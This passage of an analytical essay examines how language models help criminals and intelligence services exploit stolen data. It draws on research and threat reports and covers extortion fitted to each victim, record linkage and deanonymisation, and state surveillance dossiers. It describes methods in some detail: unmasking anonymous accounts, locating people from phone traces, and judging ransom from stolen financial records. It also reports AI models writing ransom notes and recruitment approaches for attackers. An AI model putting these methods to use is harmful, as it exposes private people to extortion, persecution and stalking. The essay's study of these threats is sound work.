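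On the scanned pages, the older method's standard text-recognition software transcribed only 369 of the numbers correctly. The search tool then missed most of those, partly because it relied on nearby words such as "social security number", which the transcription had garbled or moved. The model read the page as an image and could cope with handwriting. However, the researchers checked the older software's transcriptions only against numbers the model had already found, so the test could not reveal numbers that the software transcribed but the model missed.

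Valuable items were rare among the web images, so at a cent per image, each of the 12 real finds cost more than $800. A person also had to discard about 200 false alarms to get them. A personal phone is a much richer source. From 540 photographs that one of the researchers had taken in a year, a small open-weight model and Claude together recovered relatives' birth dates and addresses, and medical information from a scanned invoice.

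### Secrets spread over many messages

A program can find a password by checking messages one at a time, but many valuable secrets are spread across several messages. To look for these, Carlini and colleagues sorted the Enron mail into 150 collections, one for each employee. They gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to.

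Although the researchers had not asked about affairs, the model reported that one trader was having one with a colleague. He exchanged affectionate messages about groceries and errands with one woman, whom the model took to be his wife, and flirted and arranged secret meetings with another. Each email would have looked fairly ordinary by itself.

A person could have found this too. Half a million emails divided among 150 people is about 3,300 each, which a legal reviewer reading 50 documents an hour could finish in 67 hours. A private detective hired to investigate that trader would have needed less than two weeks. But reading everyone's mail without suspecting anyone in particular would have taken 10,000 hours, and few blackmailers would have paid for that.

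In early 2025 the model was also expensive, costing several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection, and no cheaper model found the affair reliably. Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. That conclusion is already dated. If the price of this level of ability has fallen at the rates Roodman and Bye measured for Epoch AI, a job that cost $3,000 in May 2025 now costs between about $50 and $260.

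One affair is also weak evidence of how well a model finds secrets. Nobody has read all the mail to count the secrets it missed, so its recall is unknown. The Enron emails have been public for more than 20 years, so Claude may have learned something about them in training, which it could not have done with a newly stolen mailbox.

The recordings show more clearly how a model estimates value. The researchers told a Google model to transcribe each call and rate any sensitive passage from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the speakers if made public. A partial password or serious misconduct at work rated 3, and clear evidence of a crime rated 5. The model also had to quote the passage, explain the problem and name the person concerned, which made its ratings easy to check. In one call it flagged, a man asked power plant staff to "get a little creative" and invent a reason for shutting down.

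The 680 recordings lasted about 23 hours in total, so the analysis cost at most 65 cents per hour of audio. At that price, analyzing the 1.2 million hours of audio that the FBI had not reviewed by its 2009 audit would have cost about $780,000, roughly a hundredth of its language budget for 2004. The FBI's recordings would have been harder for the model to analyze, because Enron's staff spoke English and talked quite openly, while many of the FBI's targets spoke other languages and expected someone to be listening.

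### Extortion fitted to each victim

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It works on almost everyone, but Carlini and colleagues argue that victims would usually pay more for something other than getting their files back. Because some victims have backups, many gangs also threaten to publish what they have copied, but they choose the material crudely and may release gigabytes of files that embarrass nobody. A model that reads all the stolen data could look for whatever each victim would pay most to keep private.

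Reading stolen files also helps a gang decide how much ransom to demand. Suppose four companies would pay at most $100,000, $150,000, $250,000 and $400,000. If the gang has to demand the same amount from each, its best choice is $250,000, which two companies would pay, for a total of $500,000. If it knew each company's limit, it could collect $900,000. Stolen financial records show what a company can afford, but that is only a rough guide to what it will pay, and a demand above its limit earns nothing. Gangs could also have collected some of the extra $400,000 before AI, because they were already looking up their victims' revenue.

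In a 2025 study, *Ransomware 3.0*, researchers at New York University built a prototype in which a language model ran an attack from start to finish. The model surveyed the machine, chose the files, wrote the malicious code and composed the ransom note. In tests on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, it correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the machine.

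Whether 63% is good enough depends on what the thief needs. If a machine holds k files that would each support a threat, and the model finds each with probability R, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − R)^k

If the model has a 63% chance of finding any given useful file (R = 0.63) and there are three such files, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is good enough for a blackmailer who can use any of the three, but a spy who needs one particular file has a 37% chance of missing it. The 95% figure assumes that misses are independent, which is optimistic, since a model that overlooks one handwritten note will probably overlook the next. The study also didn't have a person search the same files, so it measured the model's accuracy but not how much a criminal would gain from using it.

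Carlini and colleagues add that criminals can tolerate mistakes. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses 10% of the income. This is right for a password that turns out not to work, but less convincing for blackmail, because a victim who receives a threat based on a misread email learns that someone has broken in and that the thief does not understand what he has stolen.

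Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who did much of this. The criminal, whom the company labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it. Claude helped choose what to copy, read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes to match. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal set up the operation, gave Claude standing instructions and would receive any ransom paid.

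This is the closest real case to the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had predicted three months earlier. It shows that a criminal found the method worth using, and the number of victims suggests that it saved a lot of reading. It is unclear whether the method raised more money, because Anthropic gave figures for the demands but not for payments, and there is no similar gang without AI to compare. A person with the same financial accounts could have found a company's revenue and cash in an hour or so, or a few days for all 17 victims, so Claude may well have contributed more to the break-ins than to analyzing the stolen data.

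In some of the largest recent thefts, the criminals hardly needed to read the data once they had it, because its value was obvious. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. AI agents helped them find their way around unfamiliar systems and copy databases. Anthropic observed that the people giving orders often did not know where the valuable data was and left the AI to find it.

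### A drone vision system from a stolen software kit

The value of stolen data is seldom so obvious to spies. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic found the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

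The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and mail from at least eight other organisations, including a prosecutor's office and a military college. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It took more than 300,000 identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a North African government authority.

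Anthropic wrote that the group used AI for "the extraction and organization of hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data". People chose each target and reviewed the results. Organising the data may have involved much less than reading it all. A hundred gigabytes of plain text is about 25 billion tokens, which would cost $2,500 to process with Claude Haiku 5.5 at current prices and $100,000 with Opus 5.5. The actual amount of text was surely smaller, because attachments and images take up most of a mailbox, but it would still be cheaper to have a model write a short program that sorts files by owner, date and type, and then read only the promising ones. Anthropic listed this work under collection and exfiltration, which fits sorting better than interpretation.

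The drone vision system is a clearer example of analysis. The group stole a complete software development kit, a package of code and documentation that lets a customer's programmers build on a product. Such a kit documents how to call the software's functions, but not how the maker designed the product or where it bought the parts. An analyst has to infer those facts from clues, such as a driver written for one camera chip or a setting for an unreleased model. Working backwards from a finished product to its design is called reverse engineering.

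After several days, the group had worked out the system's architecture, its hardware components, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A keyword search could not have found most of this, because it had to be pieced together from many technical details. A military could use such information to look for ways to blind an enemy's drone, and a spy service could target the suppliers next.

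It is unclear how much of the reverse engineering Claude did. Anthropic wrote only that "they", the hackers, spent several days on it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also attributes the work to the hackers. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, states that they used Claude for it, but his article draws on the same report, so it is not separate confirmation. He is probably right, because Anthropic learns about such groups mainly from what they do with Claude and would have had little other view of the work. Even so, Claude may have done most of it or only answered a few questions for an experienced engineer.

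There is also little evidence that the result was better than the Russians could have managed without AI. Anthropic, which looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, judged that this group, like several others, processed more stolen data than any individual operator could handle manually. That comparison makes sense for a lone criminal, but Russia's foreign intelligence service has more engineers and Ukrainian speakers to draw on, so a fairer comparison is with a team of them working without AI. Several days is fast for taking apart an unfamiliar vision system, but outsiders can't tell how fast without knowing the size of the kit or the number of people involved.

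AI may have given the group a real advantage by letting it process more stolen material. Unlike the FBI, the group did not need to find cleared linguists for the WhatsApp conversations, and it could sort one victim's mail while stealing from the next. If its engineers were busy, a model that did a week of their work would have let them work on a second drone. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how such services usually work.

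### Chinese and North Korean hackers in Google's report

Google, which can see how people misuse its Gemini models, has found other states using AI in the same way. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI platforms to analyse stolen information, as well as to impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. The finding comes from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which its threat intelligence group published on 16 November.

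Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google had previously mostly described hackers using AI to speed up work that people still directed, such as summarising stolen data. He doesn't report how much data was summarised, whose it was or how many hours AI saved. The intrusion that Google presented as a turning point ran without a human at any stage, which is a change in how hackers gain access.

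Google's evidence therefore adds to the known users but doesn't measure what they gain. It does make it less likely that the cases Anthropic published reflect some peculiarity of Claude or its customers. Hackers working for several governments, and using different companies' models, have all thought it worth giving stolen material to an AI. They could be wrong about its value, but they are in a better position to judge than most outsiders.

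The most detailed public description of AI doing the later steps for spies concerns openly available documents rather than stolen ones. Anthropic found that GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two undergraduates, ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect documents such as American military publications and contract notices, even while the operators were away. Another program summarised each document, scored it, wrote it up in the style of an intelligence report and sent the digests to a website for people to read. Using the same program on a stolen mailbox would take little extra work, and the operators already had stolen data, including student records from an education company and citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic did not report that they had tried this, or that anyone acted on the digests.

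## Linking records to identify, profile and locate people

A list of names, telephone numbers and addresses, such as the one GTG-10007 stole, becomes valuable when the thief compares it with other lists and finds the same person in several of them. The list contains no secrets, and the thief learns very little from it alone.

### How weak clues add up to a name

Record linkage means working out which entries in different collections of data belong to the same person. Suppose the minister who wanted the lowest price from Norvane, the fictional shipbuilder, now wants an informant inside the company. His intelligence service could link three sources: the staff directory stolen with Norvane's mail, a hotel chain's guest records from an earlier theft, and a public forum where someone who calls himself Skarv complains about his gambling debts and his job at a shipyard.

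If the service can match Skarv to a Norvane accountant, it then has to classify him. He might be a target who knows something useful, a friend or relative of one, or nobody of interest. An accountant with debts is a promising recruit. Finally, the service has to work out where he will be and when, which it can do from the guest records if he stays at the same hotel every March.

None of Skarv's posts gives his name, but weak clues multiply. Say that Norvane has 2,000 employees, and that Skarv has mentioned working in accounts (1 in 40 employees), having twins (1 in 50) and growing up in Tromsø (1 in 20). The number of employees who would fit all three clues by chance is

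2,000 × 1/40 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.05

If one employee fits the clues, he is very probably Skarv. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, that Skarv told the truth and that his shipyard is Norvane.

A few details are enough to single out most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that postcode, birth date and sex distinguish 87% of Americans, and that knowing where someone was at four different times distinguishes 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Researchers have known this for years, so a lack of distinctive data was never the obstacle to identifying people.

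An ordinary database can match clues stored in labelled columns, and Chinese intelligence could have used one on the OPM files. Skarv's clues, however, are scattered through hundreds of posts about other things. Until recently, a person had to read the posts, notice the clues and look for someone who fitted them. A language model can now do all three.

Spies already combine stolen records this way. The Russian group GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Anthropic found that the group could combine guest information from hotel systems with data from guests' devices to choose its next targets. This analysis led to further access, because the group used the same Wi-Fi networks to send malware to guests.

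### Protection by cost rather than secrecy

Targeters, the people in an intelligence agency who find and locate targets, are scarce and take a long time to train. Anthropic argues that this scarcity has protected most people better than secrecy has. Much of the information a targeter needs is online, for sale or already in some agency's archive, but searching and comparing it has taken too much work to do for anyone unimportant. If AI made this analysis easy, it would expose people who never had any secrets to steal, and it would let small groups do work that only states have had the staff to do.

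American lawyers had the same argument about satellite tracking. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, measured that practical protection in dollars. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour, and following someone on foot without being noticed takes about five agents, so 28 days and nights would cost $168,000. They suggested that courts treat a new technique as a likely violation of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the old one.

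Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of collecting someone's locations but not of reviewing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier addressed the work of reviewing in his blog essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023). He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they call, from spying, which finds out what they say. Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap, but someone still had to listen to the conversations. Schneier predicted, without measurements, that AI would remove this limit and that governments would then search everyone's conversations in bulk, including old ones.

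### Anthropic's tests of finding and fixing

In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers published tests of how well models match and classify social media accounts. They had a model write posts for characters in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, with each character's posts spread over WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The models under test had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person, and whether that person was a target, a target's close associate or irrelevant. There were 200 tasks: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them.

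The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The triage program that sorted Norvane's mail, with a precision of 15% and a recall of 75%, would score 0.25, although it was very useful to its six readers. F1 is a reasonable way to rank models, but a poor guide to how much any of them would help a particular attacker.

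Claude Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and classifying people. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks but fell behind in the hard ones, where the characters were more careful not to leave clues. At classifying people, it was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

The comparison of 11 minutes for Mythos Preview with 2.5 hours for a human reader comes from these tasks. It leaves out the time a person would need to analyse the posts, so the gap is probably wider. However, Anthropic conceded that the posts were repetitive and sounded artificial, and clues written by one model may be unusually easy for another to find.

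The location tests used real material. In one, models had to work out from the image alone where each of 6,000 Flickr photographs was taken. In another, they had to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's posts, using a restricted search tool. The posts came from a 2010 research collection that replaced users' names with code numbers.

| Model | Median error, photos | Photos placed within 1 km | Median error, Twitter users' homes |
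|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |

Anthropic compared the models' performance on photographs with that of people playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street scene. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, and players in the much weaker Gold Division had a median error of 1,714 km. The players had more information than a single photograph provides, because they could turn and move around in Google Street View, though Flickr pictures also vary more than street scenes do. Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at this task. That may well be true, but nobody has tested people on the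 same 6,000 pictures.

The median error also doesn't show how often a model places a photo precisely, which matters most to someone trying to find a person. An error of 37 km is too large to identify an address. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within a kilometre, which makes it the more dangerous of the two. Knowledge of obscure places seems to explain much of the difference between models. Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, while Sonnet 5 chose a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand.

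The Twitter results are weaker than they first look. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one of six models guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Anthropic judged that 23 of those were lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby. Another 95 users had revealed their location by naming a hall of residence, a venue or a street. The models found the remaining 17 only from hints such as slang, local sports teams and bus lines. An attacker with one model would find fewer than 135 people, and would not know which answers were right.

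An open-weight model, GLM 5.2, nearly matched Sonnet 5 on this test, with a median error of 31.0 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. Anthropic thinks it may have limited the models' performance by barring them from searching for a user's exact words and from identifying anyone. The models often tried to identify people anyway. Two of them looked up the surname of a user's late grandmother in genealogy records and found the right metropolitan area for the family, but still missed the user's home by about 90 km.

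These tests measured what models can do but not uplift, as Anthropic acknowledged. No human targeters worked on the same material, so we don't know how much time a model would save them or how much more accurate it would make them. The tests also involved working out where people lived or had once taken a picture, which is much easier than finding out where someone is now.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

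Research from 2026 on identifying anonymous people comes closer to the real task. Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. The researchers estimated that the same work could take a dedicated investigator hours.

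They also built a version for searching a large collection and used it to look for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first summarised each account. Software turned the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and picked the 100 candidates nearest to each LinkedIn profile. Models then compared those candidates with the profile, chose one and gave a confidence rating, and the researchers discarded matches below a confidence threshold.

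At 99% precision, the method found 45% of the people. Embeddings alone found 4%, and an older statistical method, which two researchers devised in the 2000s to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model weigh the evidence, which used to require a person.

Having more accounts to search makes people only a little harder to find. At 90% precision, the method found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated that it would find about 45% among a million.

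A more serious difficulty for the attacker is that many targets have no account to find. Let π be the share of targets who do have one, T the share of those whom the attacker identifies correctly, and W the share for whom the attacker picks the wrong account. Let F be the share of the other targets for whom the attacker names an account anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

If T is 50%, W is 3% and F is 2% (invented values), precision is 94% when every target has an account. It falls to 20% when only one target in a hundred has one, so four out of five people on the attacker's list did not write the material attributed to them. An attacker can set a higher threshold to reduce false matches. Lermen and colleagues found that their methods could still reach 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match, but they then found only 9% of the targets who had one.

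Their subjects were also easy to find, since people who link an account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much the results depend on who is tested. Wen and Li had a model write an interview, without names, for each of 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47 to 48% of these people, and two of the five used open-weight models. But when Wen and Li went through 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. More of the interviewees may have been identifiable, since there was no answer key. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48% to how exposed an ordinary person is.

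Removing names does little to protect the people exposed. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85% of them. For the six best set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore act on the high-confidence names and ignore the rest.

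The subject of a conversation also affects how easily its author can be identified. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports an attempt to match anonymous AI chats to their authors using only embeddings. The attempt succeeded at least once for 50 to 75% of about 30 users in a collection of programming chats, but for no more than 10% of users in a larger, general collection.

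Agents can also analyze logs and ratings, which stolen data often contains instead of prose. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 customers. Given eight of a customer's ratings, with errors added, the old method and the agents all succeeded about 97 to 99% of the time. With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 identified 79% of the customers, compared with 56 to 60% for the old method and 53% for an agent running Claude 4.5. The old method took specialists to design, while the agents needed only a general description of the task, which matters more to a thief who can't hire specialists than GPT-5's gain of about 20 points.

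Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a 2006 release by the internet company AOL, after removing any in which users had obviously named themselves. The agent identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence, linking their names to searches about illness, debt or divorce. This one-in-four rate is not typical, because the researchers had picked histories with recurring places, jobs and interests.

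### From phone locations to a front door

Location records are among the most revealing data that can be stolen or sold. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. A chain of AI agents found where each phone was at night, looked up the address, checked an official register to see whether the building was a house or a block of flats, and searched public directories and employers' websites for a resident whose workplace matched the location data.

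The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, or about $5.35 per correct name. A 2007 study named about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces, using a telephone directory and hand-written rules.

This study tests Anthropic's argument that the effort of identifying people protects them more than secrecy does. The researchers searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources. Only the effort required had protected those 25, and the agents found 18 of them. The other 18 of the 43 had left too little in public for a confident identification, and more work would not have helped. The argument is therefore right for a little over half of this small group. An attacker who had also stolen a bank's customer list could find many of the rest, but would first need access to the bank's data.

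None of these studies measured how long people would take on the same cases. Thees and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Robin Staab and others, which found that models inferred traits such as income and location from online posts about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than human investigators. This is good evidence that models save labour in profiling, but the ratios could be quite different for naming someone, which requires more searching and checking.

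### What security services have done with it

States have been using Claude to link records and to identify, profile and locate people, according to the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Most of the data came from public websites, chat groups or the state's own telephone network, so the operators had to do little or no hacking.

AI saved the most labour in a Chinese operation, GTG-14020, that compiled files on religious leaders. Its targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The operators gave Claude a template and sources in several languages. Each file had to list the person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", the Communist Party's term for something it can use as leverage. The operators also collected birth dates, immigration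 dates and floor plans of places of worship.

Anthropic wrote that the unit had once consisted of many teams of analysts and had shrunk to one office that produced thousands of investigations a month. If "thousands" means 3,000 and an analyst would need a working day for each, the office was doing the work of about 140 people. Anthropic did not give the earlier headcount or indicate how good the files were, and a template that requires a scandal for everyone will tend to produce one whether or not it is real.

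Other Chinese cases involved far less material. A contractor that Anthropic labels GTG-14022 had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings on threats to political stability. One person could read 30 articles in a couple of hours, so Claude mostly saved time on translating, rewording and formatting, tasks that hardly limited what the state could know. In another case, GTG-14021, a state security bureau asked for the assembly point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. This was also a small task, because march organisers have to tell people where to go.

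Claude's contribution is harder to judge in Iran's case. Two units connected to Iran's security agencies, together labelled GTG-34007, shared a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file had fields for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At 20 words each, the tweets would take one person about five weeks to read. But social network analysis mostly means counting who replies to whom and who reposts whom. Ordinary software could already do this before language models, so Claude may mainly have saved the unit from hiring a programmer.

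The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic did not say how many of those profiles involved AI, so the number is a better measure of the organisation's size than of how much AI helped it. The other unit used Claude to build tools for collecting identities. One matched telephone numbers to names. Another was a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, which harvested users' identities from social networks.

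In Mali, Claude again contributed only programming. GTG-50027, a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. A language model writes a dossier for any telephone number an officer enters. The consultant had the system's warrant requirement removed.

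The models that write those dossiers run on the service's own machines, so the system kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Nobody outside Mali can count what the models produce, but the case shows that a poor country's intelligence service considered local models good enough for the analysis. Because the system keeps its records indefinitely, the service can also look into the past of someone it has only just become interested in, as Schneier had predicted.

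### A hacktivist's search engine

Only one of the main cases started with a large number of hacked files. In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacker working alone, targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

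With Claude's help, the hacker then built a search engine called "fafsearch" and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health numbers and information from breaches of justice systems. The program converted telephone and identity numbers to a standard form, so that "06 12 34 56 78" in one file would match "+33 6 12 34 56 78" in another. It then compared old leaks with the newly stolen data and ranked the results. The hacker put the search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

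Once the program existed, most of the matching was ordinary database work that did not need a language model. The new development was that one person did both the matching and the break-ins. The published search engine also let its users find a stranger's details without AI or any skill.

AI helped with both stages here, and neither would have been as useful without the other. A political party's membership list is embarrassing if it leaks, but linking it to health numbers and court records can put the members in danger.

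### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He told Axios, in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, that officials and contractors were automating work that once needed teams of analysts. His view fits the cases, since China was watching Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and Iran was watching its exiles, long before either country had language models.

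Whether AI saves labour or adds a new ability depends on who is using it. The clearest example is GTG-14010, a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The operator used other software to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to match identities across platforms, map who knew whom, and pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because Chinese police could threaten those relatives.

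The operator, who knew no Arabic, then tried to recruit some of the people with access to the Uyghur units by offering money for information. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and acted as an expert checking whether the approach was convincing. This gave the operator, who was probably a contractor, a new ability. The Chinese state already has plenty of Arabic speakers, so its benefit was needing fewer staff. Anthropic did not report that anyone accepted the offer.

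Lermen and colleagues write that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the change is in cost, but also that many of their attacks would previously have been impossible. Both statements can be true, because an investigator could identify one forum user in an afternoon, but no one would have paid to have this done for 89,000 users. Anthropic's result on photographs is the only one in this field that may exceed what the best people can do, and the people in that comparison took a different test from the model.

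If compiling a file takes much less work, a state can also change which individuals it watches, even if it keeps the same enemies. When files take a lot of work, a service opens them on prominent people such as bishops and party leaders. GTG-14020 had files on private citizens as well, and a police academy student in the GTG-14021 case used Claude to name ten private citizens for interrogation, monitoring or interception on their way to file complaints. Nobody knows whether those people would have escaped attention before, but some probably would have, because the service would have had to assign a trained analyst to each of them.

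Profiling more people doesn't by itself let a state act against more of them, because someone still has to fill in Arman's "action" tab and officers still have to make the arrest or the threatening telephone call. When analysis takes less labour, the limit becomes the number of people available to do this work. A government with many police officers and few analysts therefore gains the most, while a lone hacker can avoid the limit by publishing the names and leaving strangers to act on them.

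## False leads and the cost of checking them

A model that searches stolen data for names, passwords or prices also turns up wrong ones, so somebody has to check the results before acting on them. The rarer the thing the thief wants, the larger the share of false leads. If few enough documents matter, even an accurate model will flag mostly irrelevant ones.

### A hundred relevant documents in a million

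Suppose a thief has 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. A model finds 95% of the relevant ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 relevant documents

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 irrelevant documents

Suppose a classifier searches a million stolen documents, 100 of which are relevant, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It would flag 10,094 documents, of which 95 would be relevant, so its precision would be just under 1%. Perfect recall would add only five relevant documents, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to almost 9%.

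*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives a general rule. At least half of a model's flags are right only if its recall divided by its false-alarm rate is at least as large as the odds against a random item being relevant. Here that ratio is 95 and the odds are 9,999 to 1. To meet the rule with 95% recall, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 irrelevant documents. The program that sorted the mail of Norvane, the invented shipbuilder, had lower recall but reached 15% precision because its false-alarm rate was only 0.14%.

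A model with low precision can still be useful. When relevant documents are rare, the share of the archive that a person still has to read is roughly the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1%, the thief reads 10,094 documents instead of a million. At 50 documents an hour, this takes about 200 hours and costs $5,000 to $8,000 at lawyers' rates. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read the whole archive costs roughly the same.

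### Why a second reading may not help

One remedy is to have the model read the flagged documents again. If the second reading had the same error rates and its errors were independent of those in the first, it would keep about 90 of the 95 relevant documents and only 100 of the 9,999 irrelevant ones. Precision would rise to 47%, and a person could check the remaining 190 documents in under four hours.

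A model's check of its own work is not independent, because it has the same training and reads the same text both times. If the phrasing of a message led it to mistake a joke about a price for a real offer, the same phrasing can mislead it again. Rereading removes mistakes that came from chance, but not those that came from the model's training or from misleading text.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and had them answer each one 15 more times. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but they gave the same wrong answer every time about as often as small models did. A method that treats disagreement between attempts as a sign of error caught these repeated errors roughly as well as guessing, and sometimes less well.

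Using a different model helps, but it is unclear how much. In tests by Tan and colleagues, when one model kept giving the same wrong answer, a model from another developer consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Stronger models seem to share more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. With only two options, models that are wrong must choose the same answer, so this test makes errors look more alike than open questions do. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, using a measure designed to allow for their accuracy.

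If two readers each have a false-alarm rate f, and their false alarms have a correlation ρ, the share of irrelevant documents that both flag is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the three models' errors. Nobody has measured the correlation for stolen mail. The table shows what happens to the million documents if either the correlation or the ratio of 7.7 carries over, for misses as well as false alarms:

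| Second reader | Relevant documents left | Irrelevant documents left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that repeats every error | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 93 | 5,600 | 1.6% |
| Shared errors at 7.7 times chance | 92 | 770 | 11% |
| Fully independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |

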